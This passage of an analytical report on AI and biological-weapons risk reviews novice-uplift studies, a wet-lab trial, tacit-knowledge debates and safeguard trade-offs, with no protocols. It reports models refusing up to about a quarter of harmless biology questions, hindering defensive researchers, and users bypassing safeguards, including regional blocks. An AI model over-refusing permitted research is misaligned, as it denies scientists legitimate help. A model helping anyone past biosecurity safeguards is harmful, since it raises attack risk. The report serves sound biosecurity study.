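Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the benefit of using AI. Across all the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

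That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose between three- and fourfold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. This is a large improvement, but the assisted novices were still wrong more than four times out of five.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices' results on the written questions are also weak evidence, because only ten novices answered them and some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

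The study also suggests that safeguards did little to stop the participants. Almost 90 percent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. But the researchers' conclusion that safeguards barely reduced the risk is too strong. The participants were answering exam questions, and the virology test leaves out the most hazardous material, so there was less reason to block their requests than those of someone planning an attack.

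Companies have also changed what ordinary users can get from their models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a system that passes virology and other sensitive requests from the newer Fable 5 to Opus 5. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological filters off and left questions the model refused out of its score. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.5 often discussed sensitive subjects in general terms but withheld practical detail. They thought its answers would probably be of limited help to novices but still useful to experienced people.

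Novices can therefore draw on expert knowledge, at least for tasks on a computer. Laboratory evidence is needed to judge whether this is progress toward a weapon, and this study was not designed to provide it.

### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the task sets where the researchers could compare the two, the best model alone outscored the novices it was supposed to help. This seems odd, since a novice could always copy the model's answer.

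The participants often didn't defer to the models. About 83 percent tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is sensible when a person knows enough to spot a mistake, but a novice who overrules a more accurate model will usually make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

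Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is right half the time and a novice working alone is right 5 percent of the time. If the novice replaces the model's answers with their own on four questions in ten, chosen at random, the expected score falls from 50 percent to 32 percent. The scoring makes this worse, because changing one statement in an otherwise correct answer loses all credit for the question.

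The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the assisted novices beat every model. The researchers suggest that people add more on less structured problems. But some of the advantage may have come from a few participants finding questions from the test online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

People who think AI has raised the risk can fairly argue that the study understates the help available, because people may learn to use the models better and an AI agent could do the computational work without waiting for a novice's approval. But a novice can't hand over laboratory work in the same way. Someone has to carry out the instructions, notice what happened and describe it accurately to the model. Even when assisted novices said they were completely certain of a test answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. In a laboratory, a confident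 mistake can waste weeks of work.

### Whether knowledge was the barrier

Better answers from AI would not help would-be attackers much if they failed for some reason other than a lack of information. People who doubt the risk usually point to tacit knowledge, which is learned through hands-on practice rather than from written instructions.

Jia and colleagues reply that the term covers skills ranging widely in difficulty. At the easy end, they place routine techniques with clear signs of success, which a beginner can learn within weeks. At the hard end is the judgment to work out why an experiment has failed when no manual covers the problem, which takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor. They argue that treating all these skills as one barrier makes it look higher than it is, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

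Their evidence is that many people have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. Amateurs, including teenagers, have done genetic experiments at home. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures still work when a beginner makes mistakes.

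This is a good argument that beginners can overcome a lack of tacit knowledge, but a weaker one that they could make a weapon. Most students learn under supervision, with working equipment and someone to ask, and their success at separate techniques doesn't show that a person working alone and in secret could complete a long series of them. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and written protocols, and still failed to make a working biological weapon.

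The argument also complicates the wider case against AI. If the simplest route needs only skills that hundreds of thousands of people already have, then lack of knowledge was not what stopped most of them, and a chatbot adds little to what they could already do. Attacks must be rare for some other reason, perhaps because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Jia and colleagues leave the question of how AI changes these barriers to a later essay.

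One version of the case avoids this difficulty by supposing that beginners would learn the manual skills through practice, while a model would supply the expert judgment that takes years to acquire. The Virology Capabilities Test is relevant because it asks about troubleshooting, and models do well on it. But a test of written answers cannot confirm that a model would help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong, so this step depends on laboratory evidence more than any other in the case.

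### Small probabilities and large harms

On the last premise, Panjabi accepts that physical barriers remain but says they are no reason to relax, because a pandemic could kill millions.

Precautions against a biological attack can be worth paying for even if the attack will probably never happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would kill ten million people and that AI raises the annual chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The expected toll then rises by 100 deaths a year. If society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent a death, removing the added risk would be worth $1 billion a year.

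The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the increase in risk it depends on. If the increase is 1 in a million, the precautions are worth $100 million a year, and if it is 1 in 10,000, they are worth $10 billion. No laboratory trial could measure differences that small directly, but trials can narrow the range by showing whether AI helps people past the hardest stages. Without such evidence, the argument is a reason to investigate and take cheap precautions, but it can't justify every costly one, because the same reasoning would then justify unlimited spending on any imaginable catastrophe.

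An estimate of expected deaths must also use the probability and the harm of the same event. Many biological weapons would not spread from person to person and so could not cause a pandemic. Multiplying the chance that a novice makes some kind of weapon by the deaths from the worst kind would be a mistake, because the worst kind may be far harder to make. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its judgment of Mythos 5.1, which it expects to help more with known weapons than with new ones.

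AI could also reduce the harm from an attack. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning to the *Financial Times* that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". This overlap means that progress in biology can help defenders too. If AI made an attack 10 percent more likely but faster vaccines cut the deaths from it by just over 9 percent, the expected number of deaths would stay about the same. But a new vaccine may not arrive in time, because it has to go through trials and manufacture first.

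## The case that AI adds little, or that the effort belongs elsewhere

People resist the case for alarm for different reasons. Some think that would-be attackers lack skill, materials and organization, and that a chatbot supplies none of these. Some point out that the first controlled experiments found little benefit from AI. Others object that restrictions hinder legitimate science, and others would rather spend the money on detecting and treating disease. Only the objection about science is a direct argument against stronger safeguards on AI models, and its force depends on how broad the safeguards are.

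### What the weapons programs lacked

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, has interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet weapons programs. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons, and that they keep overrating written information.

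Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed by scientists in Russia. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received their detailed protocols and samples but still took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans, who had started with nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades.

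She thinks part of the trouble is that a team develops ways of working that no single member fully understands, and that these tend to disappear when the team breaks up. The arrangements that help secret programs avoid detection also make it harder for their members to learn. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, also looks beyond the science, at how organization, motivation and working conditions shaped the Soviet and Iraqi efforts.

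Aum Shinrikyo fits this account. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, and its biological weapons still failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, describes that toll as small for a group with so much money and scientific talent attacking such a crowded place.

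These are only a few cases, though. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, counts the cult's program as one of only two known non-state efforts of its kind. The other is the anthrax letters of 2001, which did kill people. He also concludes that repeated failure did not discourage the cult, and that persistence is worrying if AI makes it easier to learn from failure.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gives a wider count. In a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, only 36 used a biological weapon, or about 0.02 percent, and those 36 killed about nine people in total. That is reassuring, but 36 attacks are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of causing mass deaths, the chance of seeing no such disaster in 36 attempts would be (1 − *p*)^36,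 which is still about 5 percent when *p* is as high as 8 percent. The count alone therefore cannot establish that *p* is far lower than that, though the histories of the weapons programs are a good reason to think it is.

All these cases also predate current AI models. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the instructions but still needed people who had already done the work. If an AI model could replace those visiting experts, the Soviet example would be a reason for concern. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it could, because experts often don't know which of their habits make an experiment succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide a motivated user. The weak overall result of the 2025 laboratory trial somewhat supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view.

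She wants stronger export controls, which force secret programs to combine possibly incompatible equipment from different sources, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Programs have stopped work, moved equipment and destroyed stock at the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity. She opposes regulating AI as a first response and wants researchers to observe what scientists manage to do with it before anyone writes rules. Someone who accepts all this could still support safeguards on chatbots as an extra precaution that takes little effort. Her argument also supports controls on materials, including synthetic DNA, because she holds that attackers have more trouble turning information into a weapon than finding the information.

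### The experiments of 2024

For several years, skeptics could also say that researchers had looked for uplift and not found it. In January 2024 RAND published the study by Mouton and colleagues, and OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Neither study involved laboratory work.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 main teams of three, mixing relevant skills | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students |
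| Comparison | Internet alone, or internet plus one of two chatbots | Internet alone, or internet plus GPT-4 |
| Task | Plan a whole attack for a fictional group | Answer five separate research questions |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Average change with AI | Down 0.22 on a 9-point scale | Accuracy up 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale |
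| Statistically significant | No (p = 0.64) | No |

At RAND, four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan for feasibility. The researchers combined the biology and operations scores using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. One team scored 4.50 on operations but 1.25 on biology, for an overall score of 2.37 instead of the 2.88 an ordinary average would have given. None of the plans made with or without AI reached the satisfactory range.

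The twelve teams in RAND's study were too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan at about 4.3, a score labeled "problematic" on the study's scale. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. Two extra teams with little background in biology or AI came last and third from last, despite having a chatbot. Another extra team, whose members knew AI well but not biology, scored best. The researchers credited its biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers. The team's overall score is less reliable than the others because fewer experts judged its plan, and they did so outside the formal process.

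RAND tested the two chatbots with their safeguards on. One refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The lack of uplift is therefore partly evidence that safeguards help, so it is a poor argument for leaving them out.

OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The students did not get that version, so their smaller gain could reflect the safeguards, their lack of training, or chance. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. It also found that AI saved no time, and that participants could find relevant published papers more easily than it had expected. These results are some of the better evidence for low marginal risk, at least with the models of that period.

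Both teams qualified their findings. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful, and advised continued monitoring. But Walsh (2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that discusses the study's limitations, quotes a much broader conclusion from the study's publication, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study could not support that conclusion because it covered only twelve teams using two chatbots from the summer of 2023.

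OpenAI's assessment soon changed. By June 2025, its head of safety systems expected some successors to the o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category (Fortune, 2025). The novice study of February 2026 made it hard to argue that AI gives beginners no help with written tasks.

Skeptics also have newer evidence on planning an attack, which is a different task from answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and a consultancy that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned with a model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some began without the model and revised their plans with it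 a day later. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in plans only for radiological weapons. This suggests that good answers do not necessarily lead to a good plan. It does not show that there was no improvement in biology, however, and the result applies to the models Amazon tested before release.

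The claim that studies have found no uplift was fair in early 2024 but is now out of date for written questions. Weak evidence was never a strong argument against testing, and both of the 2024 teams wanted more testing.

### What restrictions cost scientists

Attackers and vaccine developers can use much of the same knowledge, so a model that refuses questions about it from one group will often refuse them from the other too.

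*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse harmless biology questions, putting 144 of them to 52 models, ten times each. Most of the models answered more than 98 percent. The strictest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent. Other Claude models in the strict group answered between 86 and 89 percent. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, which wants strong safeguards, so they had little reason to exaggerate how often models refuse.

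The researchers had chosen many questions that were harmless but close to a dangerous subject, which helps explain the refusal rate of nearly one in four. The refusals clustered among those questions. A plant geneticist would probably meet few of them, but someone who studies dangerous viruses could meet them every day. The refusals therefore mostly hinder the scientists whose work is most relevant to defense.

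The 144 questions do not measure the full burden on those scientists. Marshall and colleagues wrote a separate set of 149 questions about research with both valuable and harmful uses. They think models should answer these for verified scientists and refuse everyone else. Their scoring would therefore treat it as correct to refuse a virologist who had a good reason to ask but no verified account.

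According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed biological safeguards on its models, including safeguards that block users in certain regions. Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. The restrictions may have interfered with ordinary research for some of them, though the report could equally worry someone who wants users in those regions kept out.

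However, a refusal rate doesn't measure how much science is lost. A researcher might answer one refused question in a minute with a textbook, while another refusal might delay a project by weeks. Refusal rates count both the same, so they don't support a claim that AI safeguards have held back a particular vaccine. The suspension of risky research under the May 2025 executive order is a more direct restraint because it stops the experiments themselves.

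The tradeoff between refusing risky questions and helping with legitimate research can change. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice in 2026, some weeks apart. The share of risky questions it refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges in *Biosecurity and AI* that some tradeoffs will remain even if designers try to limit the effect on research.

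This objection is strong against safeguards that block whole areas of biology, but much weaker against ones that block a narrow set of requests and give verified scientists more access. But researchers at small or foreign institutions may find it harder to prove who they are.

### Spending on preparedness

The last group of critics may accept that AI has raised the risk, but they think society gets more for its money by preparing for outbreaks than by trying to keep knowledge from attackers.

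Amanda Wolthuizen of Imperial College London writes in the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) that natural outbreaks remain more likely than deliberate ones, although she thinks the deliberate threat is growing. Many of the same defenses work against both. Her colleague Ghani, in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*, points to an international effort to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends nationwide upgrades to wastewater and air monitoring, and secure capacity to make mRNA vaccines.

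A calculation with invented figures shows the appeal of preparing for all pandemics rather than restricting AI. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, a deliberate one has a 0.1 percent chance, and either would kill ten million people. That gives an expected 210,000 deaths a year. Preparations that cut deaths by a tenth would save 21,000 lives, nearly all from natural outbreaks. Restrictions on AI that halved the chance of a deliberate pandemic would save 5,000. The restrictions would save more lives than the preparations only if the deliberate risk rose above 0.5 percent a year. But the calculation leaves out cost. A filter on a chatbot may be far cheaper than a national monitoring system, and could then save more lives per dollar even while saving fewer in total.

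In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which covers AI risks generally, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, keeping a dangerous ability out of one company's product gives limited protection, because an attacker can use another. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense and want it to become central, though still as part of "a broad portfolio".

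Edward You, who began working on biosecurity policy at FBI headquarters in 2008, wants the solutions AI offers to get at least as much attention as its threats. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls helping to write the 2010 federal guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Officials wanted to know what customers were ordering and why. He writes that they made good progress on dangerous sequences but did much less to understand customers' intentions. With hindsight, he would have brought in people who understood logistics and how companies deal with their customers. His argument supports improving screening, rather than abandoning controls on access.

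Preparedness also has limits, since even a vaccine that arrives in 100 days comes too late for people infected in the first weeks. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software improves quickly while laboratories, factories and monitoring stations take time to build. This is a reason to start on the physical defenses early and to delay attackers in the meantime. Scharfman and Strahle therefore treat delay as one layer of defense, alongside detection and response.

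Most detailed plans combine the two approaches. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include the governance of AI models and the screening of DNA orders in the same strategy as disease monitoring and emergency response. OpenAI's biodefense plan combines the company's own safeguards and vetted access with support for vaccines, early warning and diagnostics. In the invented example, doing both would save 25,500 lives a year, almost as many as the sum of what each would save alone. The two approaches do compete for the attention of officials and legislators, but they don't always draw on the same budget. AI companies pay for the filters on their own models, while monitoring networks and reserve vaccine capacity depend heavily on public money.

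## Does help on paper become success in a laboratory?

Zhang and colleagues found that AI roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a right answer on computer tasks. To test directly whether it also helps with physical work, researchers can put beginners in a laboratory, give some of them AI, and see who succeeds. Until 2025, few such studies had been published, and they were either very short or had at most about ten participants.

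### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a randomized controlled trial. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so they probably knew more biology than most people.

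Seventy-six people had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so they cannot explain a weak result. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group.

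Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Three of the tasks made up a core sequence. The staff provided an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and read online forums, but not post questions there.

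The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their results did not. Two coordinators collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them before anyone assessed them. The researchers had also registered their main measure of success before the participants started, which prevented them from picking a more flattering one afterwards.

### What the two groups achieved

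The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) did. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76 percent of the time. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

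Most experts had expected a clear benefit. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The forecast was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

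The results for single tasks look somewhat better for AI. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Extra measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is on task A (P = 0.059), where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI completed task A, compared with 63 percent of those without (P = 0.025). This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped people with physical work, but it isn't strong, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who dropped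 out can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

Task A's techniques involve tacit knowledge that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners completed the task using only the internet. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that some laboratory skills are much easier to pick up than people assume. But more than four in five people in each group failed Tasks B and C.

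The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse at completing all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 percent and put it ahead.

The successes were also concentrated among a small set of participants. If success on task B had been unrelated to success on task C, only about 3 percent of the AI group and 2 percent of the internet group would have passed both. A larger share of each group passed all three tasks, so some participants were evidently much better at this work than others, with or without AI.

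### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Since hardly anyone finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got. They split the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model, they estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

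The count of 21 out of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps. The one exception among the 22 was the final step of task B, where the AI group's lead disappeared.

Other records from the trial suggest that AI mainly helped participants get started. Those with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

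The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a single model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that rate, if 10 percent of beginners could do a task without AI, about 14 percent could do it with AI. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

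These pooled figures use more of the data than the main result does, and are probably the better guide to the size of the effect. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and both intervals include the possibility that AI makes people slightly less successful. The 1.42 is also an estimate for one hypothetical task and does not measure the increase in anyone's chance of completing a long project.

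Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a physical technique from a video than from text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The AI group's disappointing results may partly reflect how people used the models. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at task A, the only task with enough successes to check.

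### How many people would it take?

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

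n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.842 from the 80 percent power. The first term is about 6.18, the bracket is 0.176 and the divisor is 0.00436, so n is about 250. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used would need somewhat more, perhaps 280 people per group, and their two groups had 76 and 77.

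Because five people in the internet group succeeded, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a success rate of 17 percent, more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

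The researchers had planned for a rise in the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, which about 75 people per group were enough to detect with 90 percent power. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and a difference between groups is hard to detect when few people succeed. If 18.8 percent of the internet group had finished, fewer than 70 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling. Making the trial longer or the tasks slightly easier could therefore be as useful as adding several hundred participants.

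Either way, small effects are impractical to detect. Detecting a 10 percent relative improvement, from 6.6 to 7.26 percent, would take about 18,000 people in each group.

### What the result rules out

The trial gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI was probably below about 13 percent. That is less than half the rate the forecasters had predicted and less than a third of the rate the researchers had assumed.

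The forecasters' clearest mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do with either set of tools. The evidence that they were wrong about AI's relative effect is much weaker. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 divided by 12), which is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could still double a novice's chances, though the results make this less likely than it seemed in 2025.

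One of the trial's researchers, in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result. This was reasonable, because about 95 percent of the AI group did not complete the core tasks, even with advanced models and a well-equipped laboratory.

But five people completed these harmless tasks with only the internet, so they did not need AI for them. A would-be attacker might well be one of the most able and persistent few rather than an average person. The trial had too few such people to show whether AI makes them more successful.

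Conditions in the trial were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or avoid the police. The researchers simplified some of the work, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one complete project. But participants could not study at home, get help from anyone with experience, or continue beyond eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

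### Mistakes made before the hands-on work

The low success rate on task B at first looked like good evidence that manual skill is important. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as asking for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it seemed that the other 44 had known what to do but had been unable to do it.

In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that this count was misleading. Many people had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore judged each person by the last attempt recorded in their laboratory notebook. By that standard, only 29 people, not 56, had reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked.

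| | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

This shifts a good deal of the blame from the participants' manual skill to the models' advice. Thirty-one of the 60 participants would have failed however good their technique was. The planning could be done entirely on a computer and required little tacit knowledge of physical technique, so it is the kind of work where a language model should be most useful. But the models often gave wrong answers, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed.

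The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how often beginners could do the hands-on work. The 29 people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the other 31, who might have done worse even with the right plan. Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure, because someone who failed at the hands-on work with a good plan and then switched to a bad one would drop out of the 29, and the first failure would not be counted. If none of the other 31 could have done the hands-on work, the true rate among the 60 would be 20 percent.

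Better advice could therefore have made a large difference to this task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That is the most optimistic case. More than half of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed this task, and everyone would still have faced task C, which more than 80 percent of the AI group failed.

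Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit, which is plausible, especially since beginners often write bad questions. But this finding is about the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet tested how a new group of beginners would use it. The reanalysis also covered only one task and only the AI group. The internet group, which did about as well on the task overall, may have made just as many planning mistakes.

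### Evidence since the trial

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models. The closest thing to a contrary result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol by a factor of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a large effect on a relevant task, but the task did not include carrying out the protocols. The institute did try some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring was realistic.

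Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes a stronger statement from the institute, based on internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. If this means that they succeeded because of AI, it conflicts with the more pessimistic reading of the Active Site trial. It could also mean only that some novices with AI succeeded, which was true in Cambridge as well. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how many succeeded without AI. The institute has said that it aims to publish more of its laboratory results. Until it does, its statement deserves some weight, but less than a trial whose methods and counts anyone can check.

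Newer tests of models working on their own give mixed evidence about whether they have the judgment that beginners lack. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the scientists had to make a decision, then asked the agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided. These scores may slightly understate the agents' judgment, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one.

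The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not. This fits the suggestion that people with some training gain more from AI than complete beginners do. The Active Site trial could not test this because it admitted only beginners.

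Developers have also started to test laboratory work by simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless stand-in organisms. Simulations are much quicker than an eight-week trial, and they will become more relevant if robots take over more laboratory work. But they leave out the clumsy handling, misread instructions and contaminated samples that can cause a real beginner to fail.

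Repeating the Active Site trial would not be very expensive by the AI industry's standards. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR's account, and the researcher who wrote it thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so any single result goes out of date quickly. He proposes a new round of trials about every six months. Trials with experts would be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Active Site is considering work on both expert uplift and AI-directed laboratory automation, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows.

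## Can tests show when a model has become dangerous?

Developers usually can't wait months for a laboratory trial before each release, so they rely mostly on faster tests. These tests all measure something easier to observe than danger itself, such as what a model knows or how good a plan looks. Someone then has to judge how the result relates to a real attack.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Specialists take months to write a good one, but a developer can then run it on any new model quickly and cheaply. The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known example in biology.

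A benchmark measures what a model knows, not whether a person would ask the right question, understand the answer or manage the physical work, so a high score tends to overstate the danger. A low score can be more informative, since a model that can't answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. But models also score low when they refuse to answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores, so it took those results from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though that version also refused occasionally.

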